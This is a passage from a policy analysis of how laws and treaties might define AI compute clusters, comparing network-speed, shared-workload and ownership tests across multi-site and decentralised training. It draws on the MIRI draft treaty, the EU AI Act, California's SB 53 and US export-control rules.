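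Each link has to carry 6 petabits per second to achieve this, which is 60,000 times a 100-gigabit threshold. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centres. This low cost makes multi-site training more plausible, and a company could afford links that regulators would easily distinguish from ordinary internet connections. A network test would treat all 23 sites as one cluster at either speed, provided that it counted long-distance links.

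Epoch AI's figures come from a model of a network that nobody has built. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can find enough power, because long links add points of failure and require permits in every state they cross. It expects companies to choose several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites don't have to exchange gradients after every batch. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The copies gradually diverge, and then the sites combine what the copies have learned.

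The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google sets out the calculation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Suppose M sites start from the same parameters, θ, and that after H steps site m has parameters θₘ. The sites calculate their average change:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

They treat Δ as one large gradient and use it to update the shared model. The update has momentum, meaning it carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. This gives a much better model than averaging the copies. Every site then starts again from the new shared parameters.

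According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues found that sites could run as many as 500 training steps between exchanges (H = 500) with only a small loss of quality. The sites then send one five-hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged results after every step. For X, 500 steps would take about 76 minutes, and exchanging results with C would take another 80 seconds. The wait would add less than 2 per cent to the training time, whereas with ordinary data parallelism, waiting took up most of the training time.

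Later methods reduce the traffic further or make better use of the time:

- **Streaming DiLoCo (2025)** divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. This avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. The developers also cut each number they sent to 4 bits.
- **SparseLoCo (2025)** sends only the largest changes. Each site keeps a running total of the changes it hasn't sent and adds them to later rounds, so small changes in the same direction eventually get through.
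- **Decoupled DiLoCo (2026)** lets each group of chips work at its own pace. A central program collects updates from the groups that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and carries on without any group that has failed.
- **SPICE (2026)** has each site exchange small parts of the model with a number of neighbours. *SPICE* (2026) reports that, when links are slow, sending fewer numbers to more neighbours gives better results than sending more numbers to fewer.

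Google developed the decoupled version mainly to cope with hardware failures. When all the chips in a run work in lockstep, one failure can stop the whole run. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single group that could drop its failed chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time. Dividing the same chips into 16 groups raised this to 86 per cent. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the models did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

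Companies have a reason to use low-communication training even inside one building, because it could let them save money by installing slower links between groups of chips. A rule that combined location with network speed, as Executive Order 14110 did, might then count the chips used for one training run in one hall as several clusters.

Reinforcement learning, another part of training, needs even less communication. A model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and Epoch AI explains that chips can do this with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a run organised by the start-up Prime Intellect, the chips producing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. Site C could produce attempts for X. It would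 occasionally need a new copy of the model, which takes 80 seconds to send, and the text it sent back would be tiny by comparison.

### The largest runs so far and their cost

The largest published examples come from projects that train over the internet with chips from many contributors. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, used up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so they spent about 16 per cent of the run waiting.

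Covenant-72B is about seven times larger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join or leave during the run. The contributors used SparseLoCo and exchanged results every 30 steps. They sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, about 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits.

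The contributors were all training the same model, but their machines did not connect directly to each other. Each contributor uploaded its changes to online storage, and the others downloaded them from there. A regulator looking for a fast cable between the machines would have found none.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in the usual way on nearly twice as much data. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 65.6 for Meta's model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible way to continue a passage, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. These results show that the method works at this size, but they are limited evidence of its efficiency, because Covenant-72B benefited from newer training data, which could hide a loss in performance caused by the slow links.

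Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047 and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the computing power used for training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, but doubted that such projects would gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

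That doubt doesn't apply to a company like X, which already has the chips and only has to coordinate a few large sites. The main issue for X is the loss of efficiency. Epoch AI reports that using eight copies of the model instead of one under DiLoCo had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the loss follows the same trend for fewer copies, using two would waste about 13 per cent of the computation.

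X could synchronise A and B over their fast link and treat C as a second group. Adding C would give X 27 per cent more chips, but only about 11 per cent more useful training after the loss from DiLoCo. This is a rough estimate, because the experiments used groups of equal size and newer methods may lose less. It suggests X would gain from including C in the run, though it might gain more by using C for reinforcement learning.

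### Choosing a speed

The next table shows the average speed X would need on its link to Site C, for the same trillion-parameter model and 9-second steps. It assumes the data can travel in the background while the chips keep working.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Bits sent per parameter | Average speed, gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 16 | 1,760 |
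| INTELLECT-1's settings | 100 | 8 | 8.8 |
| DiLoCo with its longest interval | 500 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Covenant-72B's settings | 30 | 0.22 | 0.8 |

All three low-communication methods would fit on a 10-gigabit-per-second line, which Epoch AI uses as its example of a business internet connection. Their settings come from much smaller models, so training a model with a trillion parameters might require more frequent exchanges. Even with ten times the traffic, each method would need less than 100 gigabits per second.

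A threshold low enough to catch these methods would have to include links of 10 gigabits per second or less. Almost every large data centre has a connection that fast, so the test would count sites that have never worked together as one cluster. But under a 100-gigabit rule, a company could avoid having two sites counted together by installing a 90-gigabit link and accepting some loss of efficiency.

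A very fast private link between two sites is still useful evidence that they work as one cluster. Few companies would pay for 10 terabits per second unless the sites exchanged a lot of data. If tenants in a shared building have no fast links between them, that is a good reason to count their chips separately. But a slow link between two sites that X uses is weak evidence that X is training a different model at each.

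Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that governments can cope with decentralized training because so few companies have enough chips to matter. Officials could track those companies' purchases even if the chips went to many sites, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing from them. Such a system would not need a threshold on network speed, but it would need rules for deciding which chips belong to which company and what the chips are working on.

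## A shared workload as the test

Under a workload test, chips count together while they are working on the same job, regardless of where they are or how they are linked. Company X's three sites count as one cluster when they train one model, and forty companies running separate jobs in a shared building count as forty. A location test would wrongly give three clusters in the first case and one in the second.

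A draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they work together, but also if they are in one place or have fast links. European and Californian laws apply the idea of a shared workload without referring to clusters, by adding up the operations that go into each model.

### The draft international agreement

The treaty is the MIRI draft with the limit of 16 H100-equivalents mentioned earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before they began, and smaller runs would need no permission.

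Governments can't enforce limits on training without knowing where the chips are. The draft therefore requires each country to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that it has declared and that inspectors can monitor. A covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

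- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Executive Order 14110 had a similar list of conditions, but a cluster had to meet all of them. The draft requires only one, so it is much more likely to count too many chips than too few.

The same-place condition doesn't require a network. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers, 24 chips in total, in the same building. The draft doesn't mention ownership here, so the servers could belong to three different companies.

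Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would be unlikely to exceed it. Adding up the links also settles whether to measure a cable's channels separately or together. But the total rises with the number of machines. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, about 420 homes would together reach 25 gigabits per second. The draft doesn't specify whether ordinary internet connections count as links between servers.

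The shared-work condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance. It isn't limited to training either, so it could cover machines that jointly run a chatbot. The wording doesn't settle whether chips "networked to perform workloads together" must be sharing a job now or only have been connected for that purpose. On the second reading, they remain a cluster between jobs.

The phrase "any set of AI chips" is also too broad if taken literally, since all the chips in a country are a set, and the three conditions would then be pointless. Another article of the draft suggests a narrower meaning. It lets people keep small stocks of chips outside declared facilities, as long as they don't combine or network them into a covered cluster or rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring. This permission would have little point if separate stocks already counted as one set.

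### Why the limit is 16 H100s

The draft's limit is about 1/6,300 of the executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Site C, the smallest of X's sites, has 1,875 times the capacity the draft's limit allows. The draft's aggregation rule hardly matters for a company of that size, because each site is covered on its own. The rule matters more to a university department with a few servers in each of two buildings.

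Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. At 8-bit precision and half their top speed, these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which runs need approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which they are banned. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore reach the first level but would find it impractical to reach the second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

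A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Even so, they say the limit might have to fall to 8 chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called that number clearly safe, according to a note in *Article II*, the version of the definition on the book's website. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

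A critic could object that a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to do at 16-bit precision and half their peak speed. The critic might accept a limit of about 64 H100s, which would still need 50 years for such a run even if better methods made training ten times more efficient.

The reply is that the limit has to support the ban at 10²⁴ operations, which is 500 times lower than the critic's figure. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in six months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to set the ban. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the amount used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better training methods.

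A limit of 16 chips might also soon be too high, because training methods keep improving. If their efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two. They accept that no tolerable monitoring system could keep working for more than a few years at that rate, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, including methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

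### Counting operations instead of chips

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company that provides the model must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

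California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, but the law has no similar rule for adding up their computing.

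As with any training total, it makes no difference where the chips are or who owns them. The Commission lets providers calculate the total from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed it achieves on average. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. It can do the same for each site or supplier. The next table shows this calculation for X's project, assuming 30 days of training at 30 per cent of the chips' 16-bit speed.

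| Site | H100s | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 50,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 30,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 140,000 | 1.08 × 10²⁶ |

No single site reaches California's threshold, but the total for X's model narrowly exceeds it. If the chips had averaged 27 per cent of their top speed, the total would have been 9.7 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, and an error of that size could put the model on either side of California's threshold. It would not change the result under the EU's threshold, which the model exceeds about tenfold.

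Companies still have to decide which work belongs to a model. The European Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to the model's abilities. If Site C generated private training text for a model at A and B, its operations would count, including those spent on text that X discarded. If X merged several models, it would add up the operations used to train each one. It could leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of an older model whose answers the new one learned to imitate. California's SB 53 is less detailed. It expressly includes reinforcement learning but doesn't mention generating training text, so Site C's operations might not count there.

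### What a count of operations misses

A rule about training runs applies only once someone plans a run. The Commission asks companies to estimate a run's total operations before training starts and, if they expect to pass 10²⁵, to notify it without delay, within two weeks at most. But X's three sites would pass that figure in less than three days, so X could meet the deadline and still notify the Commission after the model had crossed the threshold.

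SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use enough computing, but the developer doesn't have to report on the model until it releases it to others. The law doesn't let California officials approve or refuse a training run. The MIRI draft requires approval in advance, but inspectors would learn of a planned run only if the developer told them or they were already watching the chips.

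These rules also leave out hardware that is idle or doing other work. A data centre can run finished models, or stand ready for a training run next month, without adding to any model's training total. It can also train many smaller models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Each would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. A government could learn little from California's count about how quickly a company could begin a much larger run.

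Security duties can still apply to the buildings indirectly. The AI Act requires a provider to protect a high-risk model's physical infrastructure as well as the model itself. If X keeps copies of its model at all three sites, it has to secure all three. It would need Z's cooperation at Site C, probably through the lease.

California's legislators anticipated some of these problems. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. According to AGORA, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

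### Who is responsible for a shared run

Multi-site training has one coordinator. When Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, it was clear which company was in charge. The coordinator chooses the model, knows which sites are taking part and can stop the run, so it is the natural party to report the total. Z can only confirm that it leased 30,000 chips to X and, if necessary, cut off their power.

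Kryś and colleagues explain that most decentralised training projects still have some central control, either a server that combines the results or an organisation that assigns the work, even though decentralised training is meant to have no coordinator. When they wrote in 2025, no project was fully decentralised. Regulators could usually find a start-up or foundation that ran the server or organised the project, and hold it responsible.

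A fully decentralised run would have no such organisation. The machines would deal directly with each other, and the run could continue when some of them left. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the "no off-switch problem", because regulators would have no single point of control to target. They could try to hold one of three groups responsible:

- The people who wrote the software may have no control over it once others are using it.
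- The contributors do have control over their own chips, but making each of them responsible for the whole model would put someone with eight chips under the same duties as Google.
- Whoever releases the finished model is easier to identify, but only after the training is over.

The European Commission considers a related case, in which several organisations develop a model for a consortium. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself may be, and officials have to decide case by case. If a training run had no coordinator and no legal body behind it, officials could not name either one as the provider. SB 53 covers a "person" who has used or intends to use enough computing, but it has no rule for dividing the total between several developers of the same model.

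The MIRI draft places its duties on governments. If contributors in ten countries trained a model together, their chips could count as one covered cluster under the shared-work condition, but each government would control only the chips in its own territory.

Decentralised projects are still small compared with a company like X. Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research. At its peak it had 280,000 graphics processors, and it was the first such pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. About 1,000 H100s nominally match that speed at 16 bits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that, if decentralised methods keep scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade. Epoch AI doubts that such projects will catch up this decade, but both views could be right, because Epoch AI's covers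 only the next few years.

A law also has to define its terms, because researchers use them differently. Kryś and colleagues call multi-site training "distributed". Epoch AI calls it "decentralized" in its study of the 10-gigawatt training network, even though a single company could run every site. If a law put duties on decentralised training without defining it, a large company with four data centres could not be sure whether the duties applied to it.

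### Work that changes by the hour

A company can reassign chips to a different job in minutes. It might use the same chips to answer customers' questions during the day and train a model at night. If a cluster is defined as the chips working on one job, its size changes with the schedule. Guards, permits and inspections can't start and stop that quickly. Even under the MIRI draft, which is stricter than any existing law, governments would update their chip registers only every 90 days.

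Outsiders also can't see which chips are sharing a job. Satellite images and electricity bills don't show it, and a cloud company sees only its own machines. Both Kryś and colleagues and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* conclude that splitting a job across sites or suppliers can undermine thresholds that apply to each one separately.

The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring constant monitoring inside declared facilities. If inspectors can't confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, the operator has to switch them off. Governments might accept that in a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, but it would be out of proportion in a law that only requires quarterly reports.

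A less intrusive rule could count chips as one cluster for a year after they had worked on the same job, so that duties didn't lapse whenever the schedule changed. The rule would need a minimum job size, or chips at three sites would count as one cluster for a year after an hour-long test. Lawmakers could also count chips as one cluster if they are able to work together, whatever they are doing now. That would remove the problem of changing schedules, but it would overcount in the same way as a network test with a low speed threshold.

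### The three sites a month later

Suppose X finishes its 30-day training run and gives each site a separate job. Site A starts training a second model, Site B runs the first model for customers, and Site C runs small experiments. The chips, cables, owners and leases stay the same. For the table, suppose also that X offers both models in the EU and that Site A trains for another 30 days.

| Rule | First month: one model | Second month: separate jobs |
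|---|---|---|
| Chips now sharing a job, threshold 10²⁰ per second | One cluster of 140,000 H100s, above the threshold | Three clusters, all below the threshold |
| MIRI draft | One covered cluster | Still one, because of the links |
| EU AI Act | Model covered, at 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations | First model still covered, second covered at 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| SB 53 | Model covered | First model still covered, second not |

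A pure workload test most accurately describes how the chips were used each month, but it is a poor basis for regulation. The rule would stop applying to X on the day the run ended, even though X could have all three sites working on one model again the next morning. Officials would also have to trust X's report that the run had ended, unless they could check what the chips were doing.

Under the MIRI draft, the sites are still one networked cluster after the change of work, because the links from B to A and C both exceed 25 gigabits per second. If X cut the links, each site would still be far above 16 H100s. The draft would also have banned the original run, which used about a hundred times as many operations as the draft allows.

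The European and Californian totals don't fall when a run ends, so X's first model remains covered as long as X offers it. Site A alone takes the second model past the EU's threshold within a week. But in the second month, neither law would treat Sites B and C as part of anything larger, even though B's 50,000 chips could join the second model's training at short notice.

If a rule instead counted the three sites as one cluster for a year after their last shared job, X's cluster would remain above 10²⁰ operations per second throughout the second month. X would know the dates of shared jobs from its training records. Z would know only when its lease with X began and ended, so the duty to report the cluster would have to fall on X.

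## Common ownership and control as the test

Under an ownership test, chips count together if one party owns or controls them. Two data centers on different continents go into one total even if no cable joins them and they have never worked on the same job. The total doesn't change when a training run ends or someone upgrades a network link. A regulator has to work out when one company's chips count as another's, but doesn't have to measure distances or network speeds.

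US export officials have addressed common ownership and control in several rules since January 2025. Some of the rules count chips by company or country, and one treats a half-owned company like its owner. Although the rules govern who may buy or use American chips rather than what counts as a cluster, a law on clusters could borrow their definitions.

### What it means to own or control chips

The simplest version of the test is based on who holds legal title to the chips. An invoice is usually enough to prove title, but title is also easy to transfer. Company X could move half of Site A's chips to a new subsidiary, and under a rule based only on title, the chips would then have two owners with 30,000 each.

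A majority-ownership rule prevents this by also counting the chips of every company in which the owner holds more than half of the shares. A majority of the shares usually carries a majority of the votes, which gives the owner the power to choose the directors. But some companies issue shares with extra votes, so a founder with 15 per cent of the shares may have most of the votes. The rule therefore has to specify whether it means shares or votes.

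A company can also control another without owning most of its shares. A shareholder with 40 per cent might have a contractual right to appoint four of the seven directors. An operating agreement might let a firm with no shares hire the staff, choose the equipment and admit customers. A veto is weaker because it lets a shareholder block decisions, such as the annual budget, but not make them. Lawyers disagree about whether a veto amounts to control, and the answer often depends on what the shareholder can block.

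Control over use is the power to decide what runs on the chips. X has this power at Site C while its lease lasts, although it owns no part of the cloud company Z.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed attempt to ration AI chips by company and country was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had 120 days to comply. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the limits never had practical effect. The bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

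An official applying the rule would have started by checking where a company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, were headquartered. Checking the parent stops a Chinese company from presenting its Singapore subsidiary as a Singaporean firm. The frequently asked questions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describe two kinds of authorisation. Companies from the United States and a list of close allies could apply for "universal" status. Companies from anywhere else could apply for "national" status, except those from Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

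The next step was to limit each company's chips by location. A company with universal status could build data centres in most of the world without applying for a licence each time, but it could place no more than 7 per cent of its global AI processing capacity in any one middle-tier country (Clifford Chance, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). A company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia. Adding 100,000 at a new site in Ohio would have raised its limit in Malaysia to 77,000, even if the two sites had nothing to do with each other.

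The last step was the quota for each middle-tier country, measured in total processing performance (TPP), the Bureau of Industry and Security's unit for computing capacity. The bureau would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached its quota, and its policy after that was to refuse them.

The company limits and the country quotas covered different chips. The bureau explained this with an imaginary company, ABC. While ABC had no special status, its chips counted against the quota of the country where it installed them. Once ABC gained national status, it got its own allocation there, and its new chips no longer counted against the country's quota. Chips that went to companies with universal status didn't count against the quota either. A country with a quota of 50,000 chips could therefore have held 50,000 under ordinary licences, another 70,000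 owned by the company in the Malaysian example, and more owned by other authorised companies.

The rule attributed chips to their owner. Bureau of Industry and Security officials said the party with "ownership of the advanced compute" had to apply for the authorisation. They recognised that one company might own the building, another guard it, a third own the servers and a fourth use them. An owner that couldn't vouch for all these arrangements had to name the other parties, and officials could demand written assurances from them. The chips at Site C would still have counted towards Z's share, though X was using all of them.

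A joint venture could have caused a problem at the first step. If an American company and a Gulf investment fund each own half of a venture, it has two chains of owners, and it is not obvious which one contains the "ultimate" parent.

### The 50 per cent affiliates rule

The bureau next had to decide when to treat a company like its owners. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them controlled American goods needs a licence. Until September 2025, this requirement covered a listed company and its branches but not its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is a legally separate company. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until officials found the subsidiary and listed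 it too.

The affiliates rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025), extended the restrictions to any foreign company of which one or more listed entities own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. The bureau took the figure from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions. It reasoned that exporters were already checking ownership for the Treasury and would find the same percentage easier to apply than a new one. It also invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

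The bureau could still list a company individually even if listed entities owned less than half of it. A large minority stake or a shared director was a "red flag", a warning that the exporter needed to investigate further. If an exporter knew that a listed entity owned part of a customer but not how much, it had to find out, apply for a licence or identify an exception that applied. Liability was strict, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing or intending it.

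The new rule was in effect for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Shortly before the year ended, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, the older standard applies, and a subsidiary that isn't on the list isn't subject to the list's restrictions, even if a listed company owns all of it.

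The most important choice in such a rule is whether to add stakes together. Suppose two listed companies, P and Q, own 30 and 25 per cent of a third company, R, which owns AI chips. Under the affiliates rule, the stakes add up to 55 per cent, so an exporter needs a licence to sell to R. If a single owner had to hold 50 per cent, the exporter would not need one.

Adding stakes makes sense for export controls, because the government doesn't want R's chips to benefit either owner. But it can give odd results when the aim is to count chips. Suppose R has 80,000 H100s, P has 40,000 of its own and Q has 30,000. The table shows three ways of counting these chips and compares the totals with the 101,000 H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits.

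| Method | Totals | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner must hold at least 50 per cent of R | R 80,000; P 40,000; Q 30,000 | No |
| Each owner counts its percentage of R's chips | P 64,000; Q 50,000 | No |
| Stakes add up, and all three form one group | 150,000 | Yes |

Treating all three as one group is hard to justify if P and Q are rivals that happened to invest in the same company. A cluster law could combine shareholders' stakes only when the shareholders have agreed to vote together or when they use the chips for a shared project.

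A law also needs a method for chains of ownership. If P owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of R, multiplying the stakes gives P only 36 per cent of R. But P can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at R. The test for who controls R should therefore be a majority at each step. Multiplying makes more sense in a rule about who profits.

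### Export rules and bills of 2026

The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips counts sales by destination, limiting sales of each product to China and Macau to half of its US sales. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that this would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. The limit applies to the total, so one Chinese company could in principle buy most of them. Licence holders must document who will use the chips, but Tang and Tran expect this to be hard to verify, partly because shell companies can hide the real users.

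In November 2026 the bureau began to regulate chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. The bureau's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing such arrangements from getting around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

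The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. If a data centre starts supplying such a customer after it has bought the chips, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

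"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so 758 of them exceed this threshold, as do 86 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would take more than a hundred times as many H100s.

The rule combines an ownership test for the customer with a network test for the data centres. The 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or spread across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in each of two data centres. The chips at each site total about 6.3 million TPP, so the cloud company is over the threshold only if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster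 advise companies with several sites to check whether officials might combine the sites' TPP, and to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

It also matters whether officials add together the capacity that different customers rent. The bureau's explanation refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one building, each has about 1.6 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. The figure for each start-up matters if the concern is a single large training run, and the total matters if the concern is how much American computing power China can use. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as subjects to raise.

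Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Two identical data centres in Malaysia can therefore fall under different rules if only one has an American parent.

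Congress has considered broader measures. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would confirm that export controls can cover cloud computing but doesn't set a number of chips. The SCALE Act, which Rep. Moolenaar introduced in April 2026, would have officials add up all the AI hardware in China, Russia and other countries of concern, plus any hardware elsewhere that those countries' companies could use remotely. By default, officials would refuse any licence that took the total above 5 per cent of the AI hardware in the United States. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents, the limit would be 500,000.

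The SCALE Act also sets a much lower ownership threshold. A company is an "entity of concern" if people or companies from those countries together hold more than 10 per cent of it. A Singapore start-up whose largest shareholder is a Chinese national with 15 per cent would therefore be an entity of concern under the bill. A stake of that size would not make it Chinese under the November rule, which depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The affiliates rule wouldn't cover it either, unless listed entities held at least half of its shares.

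| Measure | What officials add up | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips per company and per country | Never enforced, formally rescinded |
| Affiliates rule | Stakes held by listed entities | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 rule on H200s and similar chips | Sales of each product to China and Macau, compared with US sales | In force |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Capacity supplied to companies from Macau and D:5 countries, per data centre or linked group | In force |
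| SCALE Act | Hardware available to countries and companies of concern, compared with the US total | Introduced in April 2026 |

### Affiliates in California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law defines affiliates by control rather than by a percentage of ownership. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. The list of definitions doesn't define control, so the state could argue that a company controls another if it holds 40 per cent of the shares and most of the board seats.

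SB 53 uses the definition to apply its $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose a laboratory with revenue of $50 million belongs to a group whose other companies took in $600 million. Their combined revenue of $650 million exceeds the threshold, so the laboratory has to publish a safety framework once it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This prevents a large group from avoiding the requirement by putting its AI work in a company with little revenue. An affiliate's revenue counts in full even if the controlling stake is small.

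Lawmakers could use the same definition to count hardware by replacing revenue with the number of chips that a company and its affiliates own. They would then have to decide how to count chips owned by a company that two others jointly control. Suppose P and Q jointly control R, which owns 80,000 chips. If those chips count in full towards both P and Q, each total correctly reflects what that company might be able to use. But an official who added up all companies' reports to estimate the national total would count R's chips twice. To prevent this, the reports would need to list jointly controlled chips separately.

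### Arguments over percentages, control and company-wide totals

Critics of percentage rules point out that contracts can give a company control without shares. A company could own 49 per cent of a data centre business, run it under a 20-year operating agreement and have first claim on every chip, yet a 50 per cent rule would not treat the two as affiliates. A 10 per cent threshold, as in the SCALE Act, would include this company, but also a pension fund that owns 11 per cent and has no say in how the business operates. No ownership threshold would cover an operator that holds no shares.

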